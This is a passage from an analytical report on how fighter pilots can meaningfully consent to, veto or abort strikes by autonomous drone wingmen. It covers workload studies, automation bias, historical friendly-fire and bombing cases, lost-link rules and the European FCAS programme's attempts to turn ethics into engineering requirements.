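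Maj. Greg Search, the first U.S. Air Force pilot to operate a YFQ-42A, is often asked how many drones one person can fly at once. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he answers that he can fly one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A pilot flying at full speed to intercept an enemy fighter may manage only one input every five minutes. If that pilot divides the inputs equally among four carriers, each gets one every 20 minutes, so a carrier that can work alone for only 90 seconds is of little use.

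A single figure for how many remote carriers one pilot can supervise therefore means very little, because the same pilot might supervise four on the way to the target area and one during the attack.

### Pilots in simulators

In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) built a computer model of pilot workload using videos from an experiment with nine former military pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated fighter, commanded three drones, and had ten minutes to destroy four enemy aircraft before a friendly bomber came within the enemy's reach. In the model, each activity adds points to the pilot's workload, and at about 60 points the pilot has more to do than he or she can do well.

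In the model, the pilot's workload averaged 42 points with the drones and 34 without them. On average, 1.6 enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones and 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the drones are probably worth the extra work. But workload exceeded the threshold twice in a typical run, both times when a radio call came in, and real missions are likely to have more radio calls than the simulated one.

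The figures for single activities offer a plausible explanation for why an overloaded pilot might approve by reflex. Confirming a command adds 4.2 points, while deciding whether to override a drone adds 11.2, almost as much as planning a strategy for all three. A pilot already at 50 points can confirm a command and stay below 60, but deciding whether to override would take them over it. These values come from a standard scale, not from measurements of the nine pilots.

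A carrier that makes mistakes needs more supervision. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator. They watched four carriers for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one carrier to strike a ground target. In four of the six missions, one carrier was unreliable.

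Lyons and his colleagues tested whether one unreliable carrier would reduce pilots' trust in the others. They found no significant sign of this, which is encouraging because a pilot who distrusts all four carriers has to check all four. But the experiment had only thirteen pilots and could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons asked for replication. The unreliable carrier did increase the pilots' workload, so an air force that calculates fan-out with reliable carriers will overestimate how many a pilot can manage when one is unreliable.

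In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) of CAE USA, a simulation and training company, studied a case closer to the radar example. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with almost no flying experience hunted air-defence systems in an F-16 simulator, helped by four carriers. A cockpit tablet showed a confidence score for each of five possible targets, based on the carriers' combined sensor data. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the experimenters made the scores misleading, so that a decoy could look like a real target. Participants who doubted a score could check the data from each carrier.

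Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. It averaged 3.8 in missions where the scores were accurate or started out accurate, and 2.4 where they were wrong or started out wrong. Participants also followed the recommendations more often and classified more targets correctly in the missions that began with accurate scores. Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed mid-mission, and Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchor trust.

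That conclusion needs some caution, because the mission that began with three correct scores also had more correct scores in total than the one that began with three wrong ones. A table in the paper also gives different schedules from the text for two of the four missions. If the finding holds, a pilot in the radar example who sees the software label the first three vehicles correctly would carry that trust over to the fourth, which may be a fuel lorry.

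After each decision, the participants also saw a message showing whether they had attacked a real target or a decoy. A pilot in combat may not find out until long after landing, if at all, and so has much less chance to notice that the scores are bad.

None of these experiments varied the number of carriers to find the point at which a pilot can no longer supervise them. They show that a pilot can work with three or four carriers in a simulator for a short mission, but not whether four is safe or five is too many.

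### Answering in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, either by accepting it without enough checking or by overlooking a problem because the machine has not flagged it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

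A pilot under time pressure may also check a drone's proposal and still misjudge it. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit at the French air force academy. The participants flew close to the ground for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds a drone proposed a target, and the display showed the target, a reference point and a short statement of where one lay relative to the other. Half of the statements were false, and participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

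At first the participants were wrong about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer working through 160 examples, with feedback on each. On a second flight the next day, their error rate had fallen from 48 to 25 per cent, and their average response time from 7.5 to 6 seconds. The error rate of the 22 who had no training fell from 51 to 43 per cent, which could be due to chance.

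The training clearly helped and took little effort, but one wrong answer in four is still a lot for a step that leads to an attack. The participants were also young, averaging 24 years old, and they judged only a spatial relationship, not whether the target was military or who lived nearby. Hurault and colleagues report errors as a single figure, so readers cannot tell whether participants tended to accept false statements, as automation bias would predict, or also rejected true ones.

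The participants' impressions of how demanding the task was were a poor guide to their accuracy. Both groups rated the second flight as less demanding than the first by about the same amount, but only one group had become much more accurate. An air force whose pilots say their workload is manageable may therefore still not know how good their approvals are.

Many designers hope that a better display will solve the problem, but a simple one could make approval easier than refusal. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the U.S. Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". He wants the pilot's side of a very complicated battle to be as simple as a mobile phone, and lethal decisions to be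 "largely intuitive". A simple display would certainly help a pilot find the truck and the village, but a mistaken tap, usually harmless on a phone, could launch a missile.

### What an approval needs

A pilot's approval is a real decision only if the pilot has the relevant information and the time to use it, could realistically choose something else, and does sometimes refuse. An approval that fails any of these conditions can still look valid in the flight record.

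In the radar example, the relevant information includes the truck's position, the age of that position, the distance to the village, and why the software classified the truck as a radar. A confidence score does not give that reason, so if the software reports 83 per cent because the truck is parked on gravel, the pilot cannot detect the mistake from the score. The two crossing bearings are better evidence, because a fuel lorry does not emit radar signals. A camera picture would be better still, if the pilot sees the picture itself and not just a symbol that the same software has drawn from it.

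The pilot then needs time to use the information. In the French experiment, trained participants took six seconds to answer one question about where something was. Before approving the strike, the pilot has to answer at least three questions: whether the truck is a radar, how far it is from the houses, and where it will be when the missile arrives. At six seconds each, these three would take 18 seconds, so a ten-second limit would leave time to answer only one.

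Remote carriers could in principle give pilots more time to decide. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), from the law of war centre at West Point, says the YFQ-44A's designers want it to give pilots extra seconds of clarity before they strike, and that the law of armed conflict presumes a "decision space" for commanders and pilots. Hurault and colleagues instead expect automated systems to offer more options at a higher tempo, so that aircrew have to decide more often and faster. Both could be right about different missions. A pilot has more time when a carrier finds the radar from 60 km away, but less when software presents a new vehicle for a decision every 20 seconds.

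A real alternative is something the pilot can do instead of approving, with consequences the pilot can accept. If the truck is in open country and the fighter is out of range, the pilot can send a sensor carrier for a closer look or wait until the truck has passed the village. If the radar is already guiding a missile at the fighter, refusing may mean being shot down, and few people would call that a free choice. Planners can do more about this than display designers can, for example by keeping the fighter far enough away that the pilot can safely refuse.

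Consent and veto also differ in what happens when an overloaded pilot misses a request. Under consent, the pilot loses a chance to hit the radar. Under veto, the attack goes ahead on whatever the software selected, so the pilot's inattention can kill people, which it cannot do under consent even though the workload is the same.

The habit of refusing is the easiest condition to overlook, because a pilot who always says yes looks decisive. If the software is nearly always right, the pilot will hardly ever see a reason to refuse and may stop looking for one. But refusals alone prove little. If 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, a pilot who refuses 10 at random will on average catch one bad proposal and turn down nine good ones. The pilot has to refuse the fuel lorry and approve the radar, which requires practice with software that is sometimes wrong. A squadron also has to accept that a careful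 pilot will sometimes let a real radar get away. If commanders question every refusal and no approval, pilots will soon learn that approving is safer for their careers.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known combat case of an approval that failed these conditions involved American Patriot air-defence batteries. In the Iraq war, they shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot can identify a threat and prepare to fire with very little human help. Its operators largely used management by exception, the engineers' term for a veto arrangement.

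*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which draws on a 2003 report from the U.S. Army's air and missile defence command, explains why the operators had little control. The displays were confusing and often incorrect. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and they admitted they lacked training in a very complex system.

The operators would usually be described as "on the loop", meaning that they could veto a shot. But their information was unreliable, and ten seconds was hardly enough to find out what was wrong with it. A veto was also risky, because if the missile was genuine, the people below would be left unprotected. Poor training made a well-founded refusal even less likely. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that the problem with such displays involves responsibility as well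 as usability. An operator who gets ten seconds and a faulty picture can easily become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

Twenty years later, the expert panel on the responsible use of technology in FCAS discussed Patriot at a meeting in Berlin. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) reports that an unnamed speaker cited it as a system that had worked with highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions". The minutes add that people perform the ethically and legally critical functions there too. They record no objection.

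The remark is wrong as a lesson for designing remote carriers, because the shootings raised the question that the panel was there to discuss. People held the critical function in 2003, but the arrangement did not give them what they needed to perform it. The remark is roughly fair about politics, since Patriot stayed in service and few governments have asked for less automation in it.

Patriot crews defend against missiles that arrive within a minute or so, while a pilot hunting a radar truck can often wait. This difference is a good reason not to copy Patriot's veto for attacks on the ground. But the pilot also has more to attend to, supervising four carriers while flying a fighter, whereas Patriot's operators sat in a shelter and had one system to watch.

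### Behaviour that is correct but unexpected

Automation bias makes people trust a machine too much. Search worries about the opposite mistake, in which an operator stops a carrier from doing something sensible because the operator didn't expect it. He calls managing behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected" a new problem for pilots. Aircrew normally treat a surprise as a malfunction. Software that works out its own solutions will surprise people even when nothing is broken, and operators who override every surprise lose the benefit of the software.

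The first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft showed how hard the distinction can be. The software had to keep the aircraft at a set height and speed inside an area on the map, and choose which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search ordered a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision. He had an expert on call to explain what the software was doing, which a pilot in combat will not have.

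He gives another example in which the right answer is less clear. A carrier is patrolling an area when one corner of it becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly. The software may instead cut across the area to cover more ground, which could improve the patrol or leave an important gap. Today's manuals and directives teach operators to approve or veto actions that follow from programmed rules. In his view, they don't help operators tell whether a machine that surprises them is "smart or broken".

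Search proposes an "agent manual" for all aircraft with the same kind of software. It would classify tasks by their difficulty for the software, which may have little to do with their difficulty for people. For example, software trained for one mission in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. The manual would express the risk as a probability, based on simulator runs that show where the software is reliable. It would also rate a task as harder when the pilot has little time to give commands.

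The last proposal is particularly useful because it treats the pilot's attention as a limited resource for planners, like fuel. The probabilities will be harder to get right, because they hold only while the real sensors deliver data as good as the training data, and Search points out that one bug in the latest update can undo any amount of training. His essay is one test pilot's argument from early flights, and it contains no measurements of how well operators can tell good surprises from bad ones.

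A fighter pilot lacks the time and information to judge a surprise on its merits. For routes and sensors, the pilot can often let the carrier continue and see what happens. The pilot cannot do that with a missile, so an unexpected move towards firing should count as a reason to stop. Search would probably not object, since he does not include target selection or the use of weapons among the tasks he expects software to control one day.

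The two kinds of behaviour sometimes overlap, however. Suppose the pilot approved a strike from the north so that a missile that overshot would land in open fields. On the way, the carrier finds a safer approach from the south, past a hill that hides it from the radar. The pilot did not expect the new route, but it is a correct flying decision. It also changes where a missile that overshot would land, from the fields to the village, and the pilot never approved that risk.

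### Remedies and their limits

Of the remedies, training has the clearest evidence, which comes from the French experiment. CSET recommends requiring users to meet standards for understanding a system before they may use it. Such standards would have helped the Patriot crews, though training cannot correct errors in what a display shows.

The peaks that Andrews and colleagues found during radio calls suggest a simple form of adaptive assistance, in which the software holds back less urgent requests until the call is over. But a delayed request may be out of date by the time the pilot reads it.

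More ambitious versions would estimate the pilot's state of mind. Scielzo and Lin hope to measure trust as it changes, so that the display can show more detail to a pilot who trusts the software too much or too little. They tried a wrist sensor, but lost much of the data through experimenter error and because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal. Such a sensor would be no easier to use in a real fighter, and most of the pilots Weigand and Embacher interviewed did not want one.

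Software can also take over more of the fighter's own flying. This frees attention for the carriers but gives the pilot another system to supervise. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes how pilots must divide their attention between monitoring this software for safety and doing their other tasks.

Explanations help when the pilot lacks information. "Radar signal, two bearings, no picture" is much more informative than "83 per cent" and takes about two seconds to read. Longer explanations draw the pilot's attention away from the truck. The tablet in the F-16 simulator let participants open the data from each carrier, which is valuable on a quiet patrol but nearly useless to a pilot who is flying low and has ten seconds to decide. If the software that mislabelled an object also produces the explanation, the explanation may only make the wrong label more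 convincing.

A second crew member could supervise the carriers full time while the pilot flies and fights, which would bring the fan-out closer to what the formula predicts. The two would still need time to talk and agree on what is happening. FCAS planners had not decided on a second seat when Gen. Funke discussed it in May 2020. He guessed that the new fighter would be "more one-seater than a two seater", but first wanted to know what the human in it would have to do, Aviation Today reported. It was sensible to settle that first, because a second seat is hard to add once the aircraft exists.

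The U.S. Air Force has tried both arrangements at Eglin, where a single-seat F-16C and a two-seat F-15E flew with autonomous aircraft during the same training event, according to The Torch. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the first fighters to direct remote carriers in service will be F-22s, which have one seat. The F-35, which Germany is also buying, has one seat too, but the Eurofighter exists in a two-seat version, so the German air force will have some choice. The second person could also sit in a tanker or a ground station, where there is more room and less to do, but could then help only while the link works.

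The remaining option is to give the pilot fewer carriers. This needs no new technology, and it reduces queues, requests and the number of things the pilot can lose track of. Air forces will not like it, because they want remote carriers partly for their numbers. As a compromise, the number could change during the flight. The pilot in the radar example could direct all four carriers during the search, then hand the jammer and one sensor carrier to another fighter before the strike, leaving two to supervise, one watching the truck and one waiting for consent to fire. The handover would take attention, so it would have to happen early.

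## Limits set in advance, aborts and lost links

A pilot who hands two of the four carriers to another fighter can watch the remaining two more closely, but only while the link works and there is time to react. For all other cases, people have to decide in advance and store those decisions on board the carriers as limits.

### Limits on where, when, what and how often

A commander can limit an armed carrier's attacks by area, time, target type, weapon and number. The pilot can narrow these limits for a particular strike but should not be able to widen them. Before each release, the carrier's software checks the planned shot against every limit and blocks the shot if it breaks any of them.

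| Limit | Mission commander, before take-off | Pilot, when consenting | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The 20 km box, except within 1 km of the village | Within 500 m of the truck's present position | Navigation |
| Time | One hour | 60 seconds | A clock |
| Target type | Air-defence radars | This truck | Sensors and recognition software |
| Weapon | Missiles with a contact fuse | No change | The missile's report of its settings |
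| Number | Two attacks | One attack | A counter |

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. A clock or a counter is hard to fool, but an enemy can jam the satellite navigation that the area limit depends on. The limit on target type is the weakest, because it depends on the same software that may have mistaken a lorry for a radar. Devitt (2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor is 95 per cent confident that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A commander who doubts the recognition software should therefore set tighter limits on area and time.

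The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it applies to the missile's release or its impact. If the missile flies for 30 seconds and the 60-second limit applies to release, the carrier can fire in the last second and hit the truck about 30 seconds after the permission has expired. If the limit applies to impact, the carrier has to fire within the first 30 seconds.

The software that checks the limits should be separate from the mission autonomy. On the first live flight of the autonomy software, Search had to correct a wrong turn it made while trying to stay inside a set area. A small program that only compares numbers and can block a release is much easier to inspect than the mission autonomy, and it would not change if a new supplier provided that autonomy.

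The limits also have to reach the aircraft correctly. In September 2026 a U.S. Navy team wrote a mission plan setting out what an MQ-20 drone should do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched it carry out the plan (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). A similar plan could include the limits on force. In Hepworth and colleagues' story about an uncrewed ambulance, the vehicle repeats its route and main constraints to the commander before it leaves. A carrier should do the same, since one wrong digit in a coordinate could put the village inside the permitted area.

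### The last moment for an abort

Consent and veto come before the shot. An abort withdraws a permission that the carrier already has. It works only until the missile is released or, if the missile can receive new commands in flight, until it no longer has enough time to turn away.

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The person guiding the bomb saw movement at the last instant, too late to divert it. That bomb and a second one, which also hit the train, killed at least ten people.

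NATO's commander said the crew had less than a second to react. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, thought they had considerably more. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that even on Wenz's estimate the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It considered the bridge a legitimate target and recommended that the prosecutor not investigate.

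Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* focuses on what happened before the launch. It argues that the aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area to look for approaching trains, and that the crew might then have waited. This criticism is more useful to anyone designing a carrier, because a few extra seconds of warning don't help once the bomb can no longer turn away.

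The second bomb is harder to excuse. The crew knew they had hit a train, but they circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge because they believed they still had to destroy the bridge. The committee could not agree whether this was reckless. A carrier whose task ends only when its target is confirmed destroyed could make the same kind of second attack automatically, which is another reason to limit it to one attack.

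People can also be slow to stop an attack when the radio works. Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed about 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. In the committee's reconstruction, at about 12.40 somebody doubted that Serb forces would travel in so large a convoy, and the order to suspend the attacks came about twenty minutes later, at about 13.00. The committee credited the crews with stopping as soon as they knew that civilians were there, but an air force could make doubt alone a reason to pause.

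### The time budget

Whether an abort can work is a matter of addition:

time needed = message to the pilot + reading and decision + message back + weapon's response

Suppose a sensor carrier detects a bus on the road to the radar truck. The picture takes 1 second to reach the pilot. The pilot needs 6 seconds to respond, the average time trained aircrew took to answer one question about position in the French experiment. The abort order takes another second to reach the armed carrier, which needs 2 seconds to cancel the launch. The whole sequence takes 10 seconds, so if the armed carrier is due to fire in 18 seconds, the pilot has 8 seconds to spare. If the pilot first spends 10 seconds on a radio call, the abort is completed 2 seconds too late.

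The missile's flight time also affects how early the pilot must see the bus. If nobody can divert the missile during its 30-second flight, the pilot needs to see the bus at least 40 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, the bus covers about 560 metres in that time, so the sensors have to cover at least that much of the road. If the missile can still turn away 5 seconds before impact, 15 seconds and about 210 metres are enough. An air force can therefore improve its pilots' control without changing the cockpit, by buying a missile that can be diverted later in its flight.

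Engineers should use the delay of the route the messages actually take in their calculations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a trial in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground directed an airborne MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight connection. A relayed message may take longer than a direct one, and the total delay includes two messages.

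The time the pilot takes to read and decide is the most variable part of an abort. Search treats an operator who is too busy to give commands much like a delayed or broken link. His example is a pilot in an intercept who gives one input every five minutes. Reading and deciding may then take up to 300 seconds, which makes an abort button nearly worthless. Similarly, a pilot who needs 10 seconds to stop an attack cannot veto one that the carrier announces 8 seconds before firing.

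### Four rules for a lost link

Drones have long had instructions for a lost link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, explains that the aircraft follows a programmed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. Procedures differ between manufacturers and operators, which makes the aircraft less predictable for air traffic controllers. Pilots of older drones at least know in advance what their own aircraft will do, but Search warns that pilots may not know what to expect from software that works out its own solutions.

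After its July missile test, the U.S. Air Force promised that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". If the link is lost, this can be true only through orders the operator gave earlier. The Air Force still has to find out, among other things, how the YFQ-44A would continue without instructions, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

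A carrier first has to detect that it has lost the link. If the pilot sends messages only when something changes, the carrier cannot tell whether the pilot has nothing to send or the link is jammed. A regular signal, say once a second, solves this, but the designers then have to choose how many missed signals count as a loss.

In the radar example, suppose the link fails just after the pilot consents. The armed carrier is 40 seconds from its launch point and the missile's flight takes 30 seconds, so it would hit the truck at second 70. In the worst case, a bus stops beside the truck at second 60. The link returns at second 90, and the table assumes that the pilot then needs the 10 seconds calculated above to renew consent.

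| Rule | If the road stays empty | If the bus arrives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle where the link failed | The missile hits at second 170 | The pilot sees the bus and waits | The radar works for 100 seconds longer |
| Return: fly towards home | The missile hits at about second 270 | The pilot sees the bus and waits | The radar may escape |
| Continue without weapons: fly the route with the release blocked | The missile hits by about second 130 | The pilot sees the bus and waits | The radar may guide a missile at the carrier |
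| Finish the approved attack | The missile hits at second 70 | The missile hits the truck with the bus beside it | Nobody can correct the decision |

Under the last rule, the pilot may watch through the sensor carriers as the bus approaches and be unable to do anything. The armed carrier's own camera might help, but only if it covers enough of the road. When the carrier fires at second 40, the bus is still about 280 metres away, so a check of the road within 200 metres of the truck would miss it. A vehicle at 50 km/h can cover about 420 metres while the missile is in the air. The check has to reach at least that far, and the software has to recognise a bus.

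The pilot's limits can also determine whether the carrier may fire. If the missile must hit within the 60-second permission, the carrier may not fire at second 40, because the missile would arrive 10 seconds too late. In that case, the carrier still needs one of the other three rules.

A serious argument for finishing the attack is that an enemy who learns that carriers stop when they lose contact may be able to protect an expensive radar with a cheap jammer. But if the enemy learns that carriers always finish, it can jam the link and drive the truck into the village, either to survive or to make the attacker kill civilians. Finishing is much easier to justify against a warship far from other traffic, since hardly anyone can enter the target area in 70 seconds.

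For a truck on a public road, the best choice seems to be continuing without weapons if the carrier can survive near the radar, and holding if it cannot. An armed carrier should have fewer permissions after it loses its link, unlike Hepworth and colleagues' ambulance, which has more freedom to act when it loses contact.

### Advance control directives

Somebody has to choose among these rules before take-off and record the choice. Devitt's "advance control directive", an advance directive for weapons, is a document for this purpose and governs what a machine does while people cannot intervene. Patients have used medical advance directives since the 1970s, mainly to refuse treatments such as tube feeding.

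Devitt considers three situations: many machines acting at once, machines that act too fast for people to follow, and machines that act so slowly that people stop paying attention. Commanders would prepare by working through simulations at a human pace, slowing down a fast engagement and speeding up a slow patrol. Lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would take part.

She lists nine kinds of content for a directive. It describes the machine, the conditions the machine can operate in, and the missions it may carry out, with their parameters. It also sets out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, how to recover a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep. In flight, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and follows the matching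 instructions. It sends its record to the commander when communications resume.

For the armed carrier, an entry might read: "If no signal arrives for three seconds before release, block the weapon, continue on the route for two minutes, then return." Another entry would have to cover a missile already in flight. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the carrier in detail. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

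In the medical comparison, a patient's signature carries less weight if the doctors left out something important. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, which would rule out a signature from a commander who does not know the software's error rate. But the comparison fails in one respect, because a patient mainly decides what happens to his or her own body. Devitt points out that a commander risks guilt and legal responsibility, but the passengers on the bus face the greater danger and have agreed to nothing.

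She also concedes that, according to much evidence, medical directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan, and that it will not change its mind. This helps with the clock and the counter. It helps less when an unexpected bus appears, because a doctor can interpret an outdated directive, while a carrier may simply execute it. A directive for an armed carrier therefore needs a cautious default for anything it does not cover.

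Devitt argues only that a justified weapon should have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners. The method makes a decision visible and makes someone responsible for it, but a commander could follow it carefully and still approve a bad rule.

### Does speed rule out consent?

Many people expect all of this to become too slow. Their argument runs as follows:

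1. Combat is becoming faster than a person can consent.
2. Whoever waits for consent loses.
3. Therefore consent must go.

Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who expects planning, decisions and actions in war to speed up, and an Anduril advertisement that promises soldiers the ability to "move with machine speed". Hepworth and colleagues also appeal to speed in their case for command, as does the 2026 American targeting doctrine.

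The first premise is true of defence against incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 900 metres per second and appears on the sensors 18 km away arrives in 20 seconds. The pilot might just have time for one decision, but four missiles at once would need 24 seconds of attention at 6 seconds each, and the defending weapon also needs time to reach them.

This is much less true of attacks on people. An enemy fighter closing at 600 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive from 60 km away, but only 10 from 6 km. The radar truck may stay in its field for several minutes. If the carriers have spent ten minutes finding and following it, waiting ten seconds for consent adds less than 2 per cent to that time. Sometimes the attacker's own software creates the time pressure.

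Training cannot remove the problem where it exists. Devitt accepts that practice speeds up trained reactions, but argues that it cannot do the same for careful deliberation. So whatever the record shows, a pilot who has to answer in two seconds is probably reacting rather than deliberating.

The second premise is also strongest for incoming missiles, because a defender who waits may die. Against the truck, waiting usually means only a missed opportunity, though the consequences can be worse if the radar is about to guide a missile at the fighter or a transport aircraft. Even then, the pilot can avoid killing the crew by letting the jammer work automatically or turning the fighter away. A remote carrier should make waiting easier, because it can wait near the radar with nobody on board. A mistake made in haste can also be a defeat, as it was for the Patriot crews in 2003.

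Even if the premises are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. If nobody can consent to each shot, people can still decide beforehand when the defence may fire, at what and for how long. For missile defence, such limits can provide most of the control needed. An object diving at a ship at 900 metres per second is almost always a weapon, and the commander can switch the system off when friendly aircraft approach. For an inhabited target, whoever sets the limits has to anticipate a bus, a family returning home or a crew trying to surrender. Speed therefore justifies firing some defensive shots without consent to each one, but most attacks on crewed or inhabited targets leave enough time for a person to consent.

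### When earlier permission counts as control

One good reason to accept permission given in advance is that the mission commander may have had a day to study the carrier's faults and consult a lawyer, while the pilot has ten seconds and is dodging a missile. Devitt adds that people can remain responsible over time, as a gardener feels responsible for a harvest six months after planting. At Grdelica, a crew member guided the bomb until impact, and it still hit the train. Better checks before launch might have saved more people than any control during the flight.

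The opposing view is that control must include the ability to respond to events as they happen. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and apply force to them. A commander who signed the permission in the morning did not know that a bus would be beside the truck. That commander may be responsible for the risk, but nobody decided to fire at the truck with the bus there. Another danger is that staffs will reuse a permission because it worked last time, and widen it a little for each mission.

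Both sides have a point, and much depends on how much the situation can change before impact. One test is whether the person who gave the permission would give it again if shown the target at the last moment when an abort is possible. For a missile defence over empty sea, they nearly always would. For one truck in an open field, they usually would for half a minute or so, if the sensors cover enough of the road. If the permission covers any radar in a box that contains a village, for a whole hour, nobody can know, because it includes places the commander has never looked at. A commander who still wants the carrier to finish its attack without a link should have to approve the case of the bus explicitly, with the time and distance written beside it.

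## How the European fighter programme tried to turn ethics into requirements

A commander can approve the case of the bus and write a time and a distance beside it, but the carrier will apply those numbers only if its engineers have designed it to do so. Engineers build to requirements, and hardly anyone had written requirements for FCAS that dealt with ethics. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel in 2019 to help fill that gap.

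### The chief architect's request

The panel, also called the FCAS Forum, brought together people from Airbus, the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, think tanks, campaign groups and churches. It first met in September 2019 and decided to work openly and concentrate on engineering, according to a timeline by Wolfgang Koch and Thomas Grohs in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*. Koch was chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, and Grohs was chief architect of FCAS at Airbus.

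The panel was mostly German, although three countries would share the aircraft. Its first Spanish participant, a colonel, attended in October 2021. According to the minutes of that meeting (FCAS Forum, 2021), France had its own procedures for the subject.

In May 2020 Grohs told the panel that he had clear requirements for an aircraft that flies safely, but "very limited requirements" based on ethics, Aviation Today reported. He wanted a list that he could design the system to meet.

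He already had some ideas about its contents. He said that engineers should not automate everything they could, and that the system needed "decisive break points" where a person in or on the loop could make a decision on ethical grounds. Somebody would have to set these points for each country that used the system and for each functional chain, meaning a series of functions such as the one that leads from a first radar signal to a missile launch.

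In the radar example, one break point could come before the software assigns the truck to the armed carrier as a target, and another just before launch. A break point determines when a person can step in, but not what they must know by then or what happens if they do nothing. Because Grohs would accept a person on the loop, a break point might give that person only a veto.

His proposal for neural networks that each country could load for itself was probably the closest he had to a finished ethical requirement, but it left the ethical choice to whoever trained the networks.

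Other members had different hopes for the panel. Rüdiger Bohn, a disarmament official at the German foreign ministry, saw a chance for Europe to influence arms control worldwide through industry standards, for instance on how to program human control into new weapons. Diplomats can use a fairly general text, but Grohs needed one specific enough for his team to build from.

### Eight uses of AI and a checklist

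A group of nine Airbus engineers took a first step in a white paper. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, identified eight main uses of AI:

- planning a mission and changing the plan in flight;
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets;
- assembling a picture of the tactical situation;
- guiding and controlling swarms of aircraft;
- analysing threats and aiming weapons;
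- detecting cyberattacks;
- training operators;
- reducing the cost of production and maintenance.

They considered the last three relatively uncritical, but found that they could not divide the uses strictly into acceptable and unacceptable because the uses depend on each other. Mission planning software, for example, may work directly from the digital picture of the situation. If that picture wrongly shows a fuel lorry as a radar, the software may send the armed carrier towards it before anyone has selected a target.

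Azzano and colleagues then tried out the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary checklist of 131 questions in seven categories. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, one of them from Airbus, produced the list. Azzano and colleagues applied it to target recognition and found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable.

That figure covers only two of the seven categories, transparency and accountability. The engineers claim "full applicability" for the checklist in their summary, but they left human agency and oversight, the category closest to meaningful human control, for future work. "Applicable" means only that a question makes sense for the system, so a question about whether users can understand a result is applicable even if no user can.

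The white paper is more useful where it identifies what the engineers did not know. It calls for concepts of meaningful human control for releasing weapons, handling a lost data link, recovering armed carriers and dealing with targets of opportunity, which are unplanned targets that appear during a mission. These are some of the hardest cases for a remote carrier. For instance, a carrier returning with an unused missile may have to land near people while its link is down.

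Azzano and colleagues also wanted operators to be able to set limits in space and time and adapt them to the mission and the rules of engagement. They thought clear requirements would still have to follow.

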